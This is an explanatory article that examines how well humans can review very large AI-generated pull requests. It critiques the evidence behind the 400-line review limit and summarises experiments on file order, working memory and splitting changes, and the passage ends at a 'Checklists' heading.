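# Human review of very large AI-generated code changes, and tools that track what has been read

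## What a code reviewer does, and how review is measured

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before anyone merges it into the main copy of the code. The reviewer reads the change, asks questions, requests corrections, and then accepts or rejects it. On GitHub, a service where programmers store code and work on it together, programmers propose sets of changes as pull requests, which others can inspect and comment on before someone merges them.

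Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and open pull requests with little step-by-step direction. An agent can produce several thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read them. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed blog articles and forum threads and found that programmers' accounts usually start from this difference in speed. How much it matters depends on what reviewers are supposed to do and how anyone can tell whether they have done it.

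### From author to merge

The author first makes a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main copy untouched, and writes the change there. The author then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the branch with a title and a description of what the change is for. According to GitHub's *Pull requests* page, the site has separate tabs for the description and discussion, the branch's history, automated tests and the changed files. An author who wants early comments can open the pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until the author marks it ready.

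The author or a colleague then asks particular people or teams to review the change. If the project keeps a list of who owns which files, GitHub can notify the owners automatically. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment without deciding, approve the change as ready to merge, or request changes. After a request for changes, the author adds corrections to the same branch, the pull request updates automatically, and the reviewer looks again. This can happen several times before someone merges the branch. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) also includes another outcome in its outline of the process, in which the reviewers reject the change and the author abandons it. Administrators can block merging until the change has the required approvals.

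Google has stricter rules for approval, which it describes in the code review chapter of its book on its engineering practice. Each change needs three kinds of approval. Another engineer must vouch that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language must confirm that the code follows the house style. In most reviews one person gives all three. An approval on GitHub commits the reviewer to less, and neither kind of approval records how much of the change the reviewer read.

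### What reviewers are meant to achieve

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects came first for 44%, and improving code that already works, for instance by making it more readable or removing dead parts, came first for 39%. Each social purpose, such as sharing knowledge or keeping the team aware of changes, came first for fewer than 10%. In interviews, however, 16 of the 17 participants brought up learning without being asked about it.

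Judging design is a separate task from finding defects, since a change can work perfectly and still be in the wrong place. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a company's copy of Google's guide for reviewers, ranks overall design above everything else, meaning whether the pieces interact sensibly and whether the change belongs in this codebase. Review also means that the author is no longer the only person who knows the change or is responsible for it, and Google counts this sense of shared ownership among the benefits of review. Similarly, some programmers in the material that Agarwal and colleagues collected say that nobody owns code whose logic no human has examined closely.

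Reviewers' comments do not match their stated aims. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Code improvements made up 29% of them and defects 14%, and 65 of the 78 comments on defects concerned logical slips, typically small ones such as an overlooked corner case. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites this result to support its claim that coding agents supersede human inspection. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites the same study's survey to argue nearly the opposite, that defect detection is the central aim of review and that tools should serve it. The two uses are compatible because the survey recorded what reviewers wanted, while the comments recorded what they did. But the 14% is weak evidence that reviewers are bad at finding defects. A reviewer who finds the only bug in a change and also makes six comments about naming has found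 every defect, yet only 14% of the comments are about defects.

Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough. The programmers they asked said that, of the purposes of review, finding defects requires the most understanding, followed closely by proposing a better solution.

### What a diff shows and leaves out

The reviewer mainly sees a change as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. According to GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests*, added lines appear in green with a plus sign and removed lines in red with a minus sign, and files appear in alphabetical order, regardless of which order would make the change easiest to follow. GitHub compares the branch with the last version it shared with the main copy, so the diff shows what the pull request introduces and omits anything colleagues have merged since, even changes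 that conflict with it.

A hunk is one continuous block of a diff. Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built, shows three unchanged lines before and after the changes in each hunk by default, according to its *diff-context-options* manual page. Reviewers don't see the rest of the unchanged code unless they look for it.

Suppose that an online shop has a function that looks up how many percent a discount code is worth, and that a pull request arrives with the title "Reject expired discount codes". Its whole diff is this:

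```
 def discount_percent(code):
     # Find the discount that belongs to a code.
     row = table.get(code)
-    if row is None:
-        return 0
+    if row is None or row.expired:
+        return None
     return row.percent
 
 def active_codes():
```

The pull request removes two lines and adds two, so it has four changed lines (lines added plus lines removed, the usual measure of a pull request's size). Reading them takes seconds, but judging them takes longer, and the reviewer has to start with the old behaviour. Previously, an unknown code gave 0, meaning no discount, while an expired code still gave its full percentage, which is the fault the author set out to correct. With the change, both give `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The author has therefore also changed what happens to unknown codes, without mentioning it in the title.

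Whether that does any harm depends on the callers, the other places in the program that use this function. Suppose there are two, each in another file. The checkout page subtracts the result from 100 to work out the price. Subtracting 0 worked, but subtracting `None` causes an error, so the page now crashes whenever a customer mistypes a code. The page for support staff checks whether the result equals 0 to decide when to display "no such code". `None` does not equal 0, so that page now shows a discount of "None percent". Neither file appears in the diff, because the author didn't change them.

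The reviewer still needs to know whether the author meant to return `None`, and the four changed lines don't show this. The author may have chosen `None` so that the shop could tell an invalid code from a valid one worth 0 percent. In that case the function is right and the pull request is incomplete, because both callers need an update. If it was a slip, the second new line should read `return 0`.

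Under Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, reviewers should read every changed line, open the whole file where context is missing and ask the author about anything unclear. A reviewer who followed the first two instructions here could still approve the crash, because the callers are in other files. They would find it only by searching for those callers or asking the author the right question. One programmer in Bacchelli and Bird's survey said that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often requires reading far more code than the change contains. Of the respondents, 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed.

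Asking the author works less well when the author is a coding agent. Programmers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complain that they must reconstruct an intent no person ever formed, and so have no standard for judging whether the code is right. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a hypothesis based on opinion, for future studies to test.

### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory briefly holds the information a person is using, such as the numbers in a mental sum. It can hold only a few items at once, and they fade or are replaced by new ones. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory.

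The discount example already takes up much of a reviewer's working memory with two old results, a new one, what each of two callers expects, and the change described in the title. A long pull request may contain dozens of such hunks, some of which depend on each other. Nobody can hold all of them in mind, so the reviewer takes notes, rereads passages or forgets. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs observe in *Critique*, a chapter about Google's review tool, that larger changes are typically harder to understand than smaller ones.

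Some of the load on a reviewer has nothing to do with the code itself. Kamalı and colleagues cite an analysis of 333,001 GitHub pull requests in which 34% had an empty description, so reviewers had to work out the purpose themselves. Reviewers also have to keep track of which files they have already read, perhaps out of sixty. With viewed marks, the tool keeps this record for each file, hunk or line. GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes a "Viewed" box on each file and a progress bar for the whole pull request.

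### Five measures of review

Researchers and companies describe review with several numbers that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Formula | What one must know to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | defects found ÷ defects present | how many defects the change really contains |
| Defect density | defects found ÷ thousands of lines reviewed | the reviewer's findings and the size of the change |
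| Inspection rate | lines reviewed ÷ hours spent | the size of the change and the time taken |
| Review coverage | merged changes that received any review ÷ all merged changes | who reviewed what |
| Share of lines viewed | changed lines carrying a viewed mark ÷ all changed lines | the marks |

Only the detection rate reflects missed defects, and it is the hardest measure to obtain because nobody knows how many defects an ordinary change contains. Researchers can plant defects, which gives an exact count, but planted defects may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* instead uses old changes whose defects were discovered later. These defects are real, but the count leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

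In this example, a researcher plants 10 defects in a 500-line change, and a reviewer finds 4 of them in an hour. The first row below gives the results, and each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Situation | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Hours | Defects found per 1,000 lines | Lines per hour | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original change | 500 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 500 | 40% |
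| Author adds 500 lines of harmless renaming | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Reviewer takes twice as long | 500 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 250 | 40% |
| Change contains only 4 defects | 500 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 500 | 100% |

In the second row, defect density falls by half, but the reviewer missed the same six defects. In the third, the reviewer looks twice as careful but found no more defects. The last row has the same density and speed as the first, although this reviewer caught every defect, so those two measures alone can't distinguish a review that missed six defects from one that missed none. The common advice to review no more than about 400 lines at a time is based on defect density, which is a reason to look closely at where that advice comes from.

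Review coverage counts a careful reading and a reflexive approval alike. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests passed review without a comment, and a silent approval can follow either a careful reading or a cursory one. Coverage also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than human-written ones if the person who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer, and a lower rate if that person counts as the author.

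Some published figures can be mistaken for detection rates, which measure the share of defects that reviewers find. Kamalı and colleagues report that, in a study of the Mozilla project, 54% of code reviews missed bugs in the changes that reviewers approved. This is a share of reviews, so a review that caught nine bugs and missed the tenth counts the same as one that missed all ten.

The share of lines viewed is the easiest measure to push to 100%. In the discount example, a reviewer can do so with four marks, and the checkout page still crashes. A record of reading might still help by exposing a file that the reviewer skipped or by freeing working memory for the code. It might also do harm if a full progress bar leads the reviewer to stop too early. The question for the experiments, incidents and tools is therefore whether knowing what one has read helps one find defects. A direct test would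 give two groups of reviewers the same changes, containing a known number of defects, provide viewed marks to only one group, and compare their detection rates.

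## The Cisco study behind the 400-line rule

The advice to review no more than about 400 lines at a time comes mainly from Jason Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Cohen founded Smart Bear Software, which sold a review tool called Code Collaborator. One chapter of the book reports how programmers at Cisco Systems used the tool. The company published a shorter account, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on AgileConnection.

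Cohen wanted to replace formal inspection, an older and slower practice. In 1976 Michael Fagan published a study of reviews at IBM, from which he developed a formal procedure for inspecting up to 250 lines at a time. According to *Five Types of Review*, another chapter of the book, three to six people first read the code alone and then meet to review it together. A moderator controls the pace, and a "reader" explains the code to the group, which often lets the author notice a mistake. The author then corrects the defects, the group checks the corrections, and the process starts again if they find more defects. According to a classic industry guideline, the efficient pace of review is about 200 lines an hour. Smart Bear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* gives a figure of nine hours per 200 lines for the whole procedure, presumably adding up everyone's time.

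### Who took part and what the tool recorded

The ten-month study ended in May 2006. Its 50 programmers, on three continents, worked on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software. They carried out about 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, and the tool blocked any change that nobody had reviewed. The rules prohibited in-person review meetings.

Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side, with the differences in colour, and clicked on a line to comment. They logged defects separately from ordinary comments, with a type and a severity. The author corrected the code and uploaded it again until every reviewer was satisfied. Code Collaborator automatically recorded the number of lines, the person-hours and the defects, though the company's article doesn't explain how the tool distinguished reading from leaving a window open.

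The logged defects proved unreliable. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009), a close look at the chapter, explains that the analysts instead picked 300 of the reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. They found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the reviews uncovered none. The study's defect figures therefore come from 300 reviews, only about 117 of which uncovered any defects.

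The analysts defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Correcting a misspelled comment and preventing a crash both count. Bacchelli and Bird counted improvements and defects separately at Microsoft and found twice as many comments about improvements as about defects. The Cisco curves therefore show how many changes reviewers prompted, but not how many of those changes fixed bugs.

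What counts as a line is also unclear. Dividing 3.2 million lines by 2,500 reviews gives 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the study's recommended maximum. A few enormous reviews could explain this average, or the count may include unchanged code. Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that a line count for reviews should include all lines in a file, even blank lines and comments, because reviewers often find problems in comments. If the study's count includes unchanged lines, its 400-line limit corresponds to fewer than 400 changed lines in a pull request.

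### Change size, reading speed and session length

The study measured a review's effectiveness by its defect density and plotted this against the size of the change. Density was highest for changes under 200 lines, often several times the average, and fell steeply above that. According to the white paper, it was almost zero above 400 lines. The company concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

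A second curve plots defect density against inspection rate. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, density was below average in 87% of cases. The company recommended reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and suggested that anyone reading more than 1,000 isn't really looking at the code.

The company's article has no curve for session length. It deduces a one-hour limit from two other limits, that nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour. This doesn't follow, because a speed limit sets the least time a review should take, and a reviewer who spends two hours on 400 lines breaks neither rule. The article also refers to other studies and to the general observation that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes. That observation may well be right, but the two limits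 don't support it.

### Why density can fall when reviewers miss nothing

The company uses defect density, the number of defects found per line of code, to measure how effective a review was. It argues that if two reviewers read the same code and one finds more defects, that reviewer was more effective. This is true for the same code, but using density to compare reviews of different code works only if every change starts with about the same number of defects per line. Nobody counted the defects that were present, so nobody can check this assumption.

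There are good reasons to doubt that defect density shows how effective reviewers are. Large changes often contain renamed variables, moved files and other repetitive edits that may have few defects per line, while small changes may be corrections to delicate code. Cisco's programmers chose what to put into each change, and the study didn't assign size or difficulty at random. In the interview, Cohen himself described density differently, as a way to find risky code, since a file with a high density may be complex, or so important that reviewers point out every detail. He added that managers give such code to their best people and that reviewers then take extra care. A high density can therefore reflect difficult code or a strict reviewer, as well as an effective one.

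The study's other findings make the size curve harder to interpret. Conley reports that the analysts found no clear relationship between a change's size and how fast people read it. They also found that 94% of reviews produced fewer than 20 defects an hour, whatever their size, and concluded that the hourly rate is constant, at around 15. Defect density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the thousands of lines read per hour. At 15 defects and 400 lines an hour, it is 15 ÷ 0.4, or 37.5 per 1,000 lines, for a change of any size. If reading speed and hourly defects were both unrelated to size, density would be unrelated too.

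One of these findings must therefore be only roughly true. A few small reviews had unusually high hourly rates, which partly explains the conflict. Tiny changes also produce extreme densities, since one defect in a two-line change amounts to 500 per 1,000 lines. But neither explains a density close to zero after 400 lines. Perhaps reviewers did read long changes faster or found fewer defects per hour in them, or perhaps the long changes had fewer defects per line. Only about 117 reviews contained defects, so chance could also explain much of the pattern.

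The advice to read slowly has better support. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour will find half as many per line when reading twice as fast, so spending more time on the same code should reveal more defects until few are left. But the cause could also run the other way, because describing and discussing defects takes time, so a review that finds many will be slow. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every reviewer the same change with a known number of defects.

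The company's commercial interest matters most where it compares its tool with formal inspections. It claims that reviews with Code Collaborator took 6.5 hours less than formal inspections and found just as many bugs. According to Conley, the chapter acknowledges that nobody formally inspected the same software for comparison. *Five Types of Review* discloses in a footnote that its author's employer sells such a tool, and SmartBear still uses the Cisco study to advertise the tool on its website. The 400-line limit is less obviously a sales argument, since a team can keep its changes short with any tool. The engineer Jack Ganssle, who reviewed the book for Dr. Dobb's, thought it sensibly kept the promotion to its last chapter.

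### When authors annotated their own changes

In about 15% of the reviews, developers had written notes for the reviewers beforehand, for example to explain why they had made a change or which file to read first. Reviewers found very few defects in these cases, never more than 30 per 1,000 lines and most often none.

The company took this as good news. It argued that authors who explained their code noticed their own mistakes and corrected them before anyone else looked. But for long changes, it had read a low defect density as a sign that reviewers were missing defects. In both cases, a low density could mean clean code or a careless review, so the company needed other evidence to tell which.

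SmartBear, which ran the study, considered that annotations might make reviewers complacent, so that they check whether the code matches the author's description without asking whether the code should be there at all. It examined 300 annotated reviews and found many in which reviewers argued with the notes or commented on other parts of the code. This shows that reviewers were paying attention, but not that they found as many defects as they would have without the notes. Conley suspected that the notes did influence reviewers and wanted to know how often they found defects in the annotated lines, which the study doesn't report.

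The accounts differ on how the idea arose. The AgileConnection article describes annotation as a habit the company noticed during the study, with "completely unexpected" results. According to the white paper, the company had a theory that annotation would reduce defects, then tested and confirmed it. In either case, the study was not an experiment, because programmers chose whether to annotate. Careful programmers may be more likely to annotate and may also make fewer mistakes.

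### Percentages without a source

The white paper makes a stronger claim than the curves support, which is that a reviewer who reads 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes will find 70 to 90% of the defects. This is a detection rate, so it can't come from the Cisco data, and the paper gives no other source for it.

More precise figures circulate today. Del Águila (2026), in *Code Review Is the New Bottleneck*, gives this series:

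| Lines in the change | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 87% |
| 100 to 300 | 78% |
| 300 to 600 | 65% |
| 600 to 1,000 | 42% |
| Over 1,000 | 28% |

The series appears right after a mention of the Cisco study, so a reader could easily assume that it comes from there. It isn't in the company's article, its white paper or Conley's summary of the chapter. The only 87% in those accounts is the share of fast reviews with below-average defect density, a figure about review speed, not size. It is impossible to say whether someone misremembered that number. No study that reports the series has been found.

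Sources also differ on what the 87% figure means. Del Águila writes that reviewers catch defects in 87% of changes under 100 lines, while Octopus' *AI Made Your PRs 33% Bigger. Reviews Got Worse*, a blog post by a company that sells a review tool, says that reviewers catch 87% of the bugs in such changes. The post gives no source either. If Del Águila's figure covers all changes under 100 lines, including those without defects, it is also hard to reconcile with the Cisco study, in which 61% of reviews found no defects.

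A different figure does have a named source but is easy to misread. According to Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, a study by Mariotto and colleagues (2025) of 212,687 pull requests found that 66 to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of between 200 and 400 lines. Taken literally, this is the share of detected defects that were in pull requests of that size, so it depends on how many such pull requests there were and how many defects they contained. It doesn't mean that reviewers find 66 to 75% of the defects in a 300-line change.

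### How long a large change takes to read

The recommended speed can still give a rough idea of how much work a long change involves. At 400 lines an hour, the review time in hours is the number of lines divided by 400. Dividing that time by the session length and rounding up gives the number of sessions. The table also includes 90-minute sessions, the longest the company allows, and the older pace of 200 lines an hour.

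| Pace and session length | 400 lines | 2,000 lines | 13,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour, 60 minutes | 1 session (1 hour) | 5 sessions (5 hours) | 33 sessions (32.5 hours) |
| 400 lines an hour, 90 minutes | 1 session (1 hour) | 4 sessions (5 hours) | 22 sessions (32.5 hours) |
| 200 lines an hour, 60 minutes | 2 sessions (2 hours) | 10 sessions (10 hours) | 65 sessions (65 hours) |

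A coding agent produced a change of about 13,000 lines for the programming language OCaml. A programmer who reviews code for six hours a week would need more than five weeks to read it once at the faster pace, and almost eleven at the slower one. Someone who approved it after one eight-hour day would have read more than 1,600 lines an hour, well above the speed at which the company doubts that a reviewer is looking at the code.

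These speeds come from people reading code that other people wrote around 2006, so they may not apply to the output of coding agents. Repetitive machine-written code might be quicker to read, but it might also be slower if the reviewer has no author to ask and has to work out the purpose of each part.

The table also doesn't account for the order in which a reviewer reads the lines or the need to remember them. In the discount-code example, the reviewer had to compare a function with two callers in other files. In a 13,000-line change, they might read the function in the first session and a caller in the thirtieth, several weeks later. A viewed mark would show that they had read the function, but they would still have to remember that it now returns `None`.

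## Three experiments on file order, memory and splitting a change

Nobody could work out how many defects Cisco's reviewers missed. To count missed defects in their own experiments, three teams of researchers planted defects in code and gave every reviewer the same code. They tested whether reviewers find more defects in files near the top of a diff, whether a good memory helps reviewers, and whether authors should split a change in two. A fourth team used the same method to test checklists.

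| What the researchers compared | Reviewers analysed | Code under review | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file shown first or last | 106 | 5 files of 44 to 63 lines | 2 |
| Reviewers' memory, small and large changes, order of the parts | 50 | three changes showing 31, 233 and 490 lines | 3, 10 and 9 |
| One pull request or two | 28 | about 100 lines in 7 files | 3 |
| A checklist, a guided checklist or no aid | 67 | the same three changes as in the memory experiment | 3, 10 and 9 |

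People wrote all of this code, so the experiments don't directly show how well reviewers find defects in code written by coding agents. The changes are also short. The longest shows 490 lines, compared with 13,000 in the OCaml change.

### Files at the top of the list

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow the list. In slides that summarise an earlier study, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in order. A file's name may therefore determine whether a reviewer reads it early, with a fresh mind, or late.

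*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. People had left review comments on only 26,685 of them, about 12%. Among pull requests with up to ten files, the first files received the most comments and the last files the fewest. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was weak, at −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one.

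A file's position still mattered after the researchers accounted for the lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting, and whether the file contained tests, since test files often come last alphabetically. Their model implies that the last file has about 29% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first, assuming position runs from 0 at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom. Being a test file has a larger effect, roughly halving the odds.

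Later files may get fewer comments even if reviewers don't miss more problems in them. A reviewer who sees the same mistake in five files may mention it only in the first. One of the researchers looked for such comments in 100 pull requests and found them in only eight, so they probably explain little of the pattern. Later files might also contain fewer problems. *Does Order Matter?*, a study from September 2026, also distinguishes reviewers' activity from their effectiveness, and compares file positions with later bug fixes instead.

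Fregnan and colleagues ran an online experiment to measure review effectiveness directly. Participants reviewed five Java files without knowing that two contained planted defects or that the order was being tested. The researchers put one defective file first and the other last for 56 participants, and swapped them for the other 50 by renaming the files.

The corner-case defect was in a function that calculates a customer's discount. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checks for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The missing-break defect was in a list of shipping rates by country. In Java, each entry in such a list normally ends with `break`, or the program continues into the next entry. The entry for the United Kingdom had no `break`, so the program multiplied the shipping cost by 1.27 and then doubled it.

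| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it, so they fell from 34 ÷ 22, or 1.55, to 18 ÷ 32, or 0.56. The detection rate fell less steeply, by 25 percentage points, from 61% to 36%. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) restates the finding as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, which confuses odds with likelihood. Based on the counts, the corner case was 69% more likely to be detected in the first file than in the last, and the missing break was 21% more likely.

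If position made no difference, a gap as large as the one for the corner case would appear in only about 1% of experiments. A gap as large as the one for the missing `break` would appear in about 35%, so the researchers could not conclude that position affected that defect. They suggest that a missing `break` is a familiar pattern that tired reviewers can still recognise, while finding the corner case requires comparing the documentation with the code. This is plausible, and one participant who found the missing `break` said they always look for it. But reviewers found both defects less often in the last file, and with so few participants the two drops are too similar to show that position affects one defect more than the other.

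The first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1. When the researchers revealed the defects and asked participants whether the file's position had affected their chances of finding the corner case, 77 of the 106 said no.

The experiment compared the first and last of five files, so it can't show whether detection keeps falling after the fifth, levels off or recovers. It therefore only loosely supports the inference that reviewers of a pull request with hundreds of files will miss the most in the files at the bottom. Reviewers also don't read 13,000 lines in one sitting. If tiredness causes the effect, a file's position within each session may matter more than its position in the whole list, because a reviewer who stops for the night at file 80 will start file 81 rested.

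Viewed marks could help here by letting a reviewer start from the bottom of the list or with the riskiest files and still know what was left. But the experiment also suggests a limit to these marks. Participants had the last file on screen for six minutes on average, long enough to justify marking it as viewed, yet 32 of the 50 who had the corner case there missed it.

The corner case also shows why results could differ for agent-written code. Reviewers could find the mistake because the code contradicted the documentation, which was correct. An agent that misunderstands a task might write the same mistake into both, and comparing them would not reveal it.

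### Defects in two places at once

Some defects are invisible to a reviewer who looks at one part of the code at a time. In one of the changes used by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, a function moves a column in a table. Simplified, the two relevant places look like this:

```
def move_column(old_position, new_position):    # defined in one file
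    ...

move_column(event.new, event.old)               # called in another file
```

The definition in the first line and the call in the last each look sensible on their own, but the call passes the two positions in the wrong order. The researchers call this a delocalized defect, one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. A reviewer who reads the definition first has to remember the order of the positions until the call appears, perhaps several files later. The crash in the discount example is even harder to find because the callers are not in the diff. Baum and colleagues made sure that reviewers could find every defect from the code in front of them.

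They took three changes from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the participants had worked on. A few defects were already there and they planted the rest, for a total of 22. Six of the 22 were delocalized. Fifty people, nearly all professional programmers, reviewed the small change first and then the two large ones. Forty-five of the participants also took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

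People with better memories found more of the delocalized defects, but the correlation was modest (0.24). For all other defects it was practically zero. The researchers interpret their data as suggesting that a good memory is necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. In their statistical model, ten more points on the 50-point memory test was associated with about 0.9 more delocalized defects found, roughly the same as another 40 minutes of reviewing. Each additional quarter of an hour was associated with about one more defect of any kind. Since participants chose how long to spend, this could partly reflect that more diligent reviewers take longer.

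Because the researchers knew how many defects each change contained, they could calculate what the Cisco study could not:

| Change | Lines shown | Defects present | Average found | Detection rate | Found per 1,000 lines | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 57 | 8.5 minutes |
| Large, complex logic | 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 15 | 26.9 minutes |
| Large, much moved code | 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 6 | 23.9 minutes |

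Reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the large changes than in the small one, but they found the same share in both large changes, even though one was more than twice as long as the other. They read the longer one at more than 1,200 lines an hour, far above Smart Bear's limit, and the other large change at 520. Defect density, the number of defects found per line, was less than half as high in the longer change simply because that change contained fewer defects per line.

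A fairer comparison of small and large changes uses the same kind of defect in both. The small change had one call with its arguments in the wrong order, and one of the large changes had two such calls. Twenty-five people reviewed that large change immediately after the small one. Of these, 19 found the swap in the small change, but only nine found one of the swaps in the large change and eight found the other. Nobody who missed the swap in the small change found either swap in the large one.

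This is the strongest evidence in the four experiments that size itself lowers the detection rate. However, everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference, and the swaps may not have been equally easy to see. Participants did tire or lose interest. They spent 30 minutes on their first large review and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on their second and found 3.0. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews, so the results describe the more persistent participants. At work, reviewers who have had enough might approve the change instead of quitting.

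How well reviewers would do at 13,000 lines depends partly on how many parts they have to connect. The 490-line change has 15 parts, each roughly one changed method, which form 105 possible pairs (15 × 14 ÷ 2). At the same ratio, 13,000 lines would have about 400 parts and 80,000 pairs. Most of these pairs are unrelated, so the burden is far smaller than that number suggests, but nobody could keep even the related ones in mind. Differences in memory between people might then matter less than how well they take notes and search the code, which the experiment didn't compare. The detection rate fell between 31 and 233 lines and then stayed level up to 490, and extending that pattern to 13,000 lines would be guesswork.

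### Showing related parts together

If reviewers struggle to connect distant parts of a change, the review tool could show those parts next to each other. Baum and colleagues had proposed principles for doing this, such as grouping related parts and showing information before the reviewer needs it. Suppose a change has parts A, B and C, and A and B are almost identical. According to the theory, the order A, B, C is better than A, C, B because nothing unrelated comes between the similar parts.

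In the same experiment, the researchers arranged the two large changes in some of the best and worst orders that the theory allows. Some orders kept each file together, and others mixed parts of different files. Each participant saw two of the four kinds of order, and the researchers compared how many defects people found per hour.

The result was inconclusive. Reviews with better orders tended to be at least as effective, as the theory predicts, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but had only 50. They tested three pairs of orders, so each comparison involved only about a third of the participants. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful benefit. It also provides little evidence about very long changes, where order might matter most, because related parts of a 490-line change are never far apart.

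Fregnan and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify which group of parts should come first, although their own results suggest that this matters. They propose starting with the most critical files. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a similar experiment, in which some reviewers read the tests before the code being tested. These reviewers found more defects in the tests than the others did, and the same share of defects in the rest of the code. Other reorderings may not have the same effect.

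### One pull request or two

Authors can also split a change so that reviewers have less to keep in mind. A tangled change mixes unrelated purposes, such as adding a feature and tidying old code. Many programmers find such changes hard to review and ask colleagues to split them.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 people, of whom 12 were professional programmers and the rest students. The code was an imitation of the arcade game Pac-Man, with about 3,000 lines. Participants first added three small features to the game to get to know it. They then reviewed a change that gave one of the enemies new behaviour and also moved some code shared by all the enemies into one place. Half of them received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one for each purpose. The change contained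 three planted defects.

| Result | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Each group had 14 reviewers, and each reviewer had three defects to find, so a group could make at most 42 finds. Reviewers of the tangled change found slightly more defects, but the difference is well within what chance would produce. Both groups took practically the same time. The researchers had expected reviewers of the separate changes to be faster, and suggest that these reviewers used the time they saved to look at more of the surrounding code. Screen recordings seem to support this, although only one researcher interpreted them.

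Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). In one false alarm, a reviewer of the tangled change complained that a variable was never used, although the program needed it to count how often to repeat a step. False alarms matter because the change's author has to investigate them and might "correct" code that worked. But this finding is based on seven comments, and the researchers deliberately did not adjust for having tested several outcomes. The usual adjustment for three types of comment would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, which the result would not meet. The researchers also list more suggested improvements as a benefit of splitting, although their test found no significant difference.

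Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting changes anyway, since it did no visible harm and may have helped. This is reasonable advice for authors who can split a change with little effort. But 14 people per group are too few to rule out that splitting raises or lowers the detection rate. In the earlier study they set out to repeat, by Tao and Kim (2015), students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about the same time.

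The experiment is a poor test of splitting very large changes because its tangled change was only about 100 lines. Splitting 2,000 lines could help much more, but the parts might have to be very small. Ten pull requests of about 200 lines would each be close in size to the 233-line jEdit change, where reviewers found only 35% of the defects. Matching the 31-line change, where they found 59%, would take about 65 pull requests. Someone would still have to read all 2,000 lines, which may be just as tiring. Splitting might also hide delocalized defects. If one pull request changes what a function returns and another changes its callers, reviewers might approve both without noticing that they are incompatible, especially if different people review each one. Di Biase and colleagues reduced this risk by splitting their change by purpose, but a large change with a single purpose may be harder to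 divide cleanly.

### Checklists

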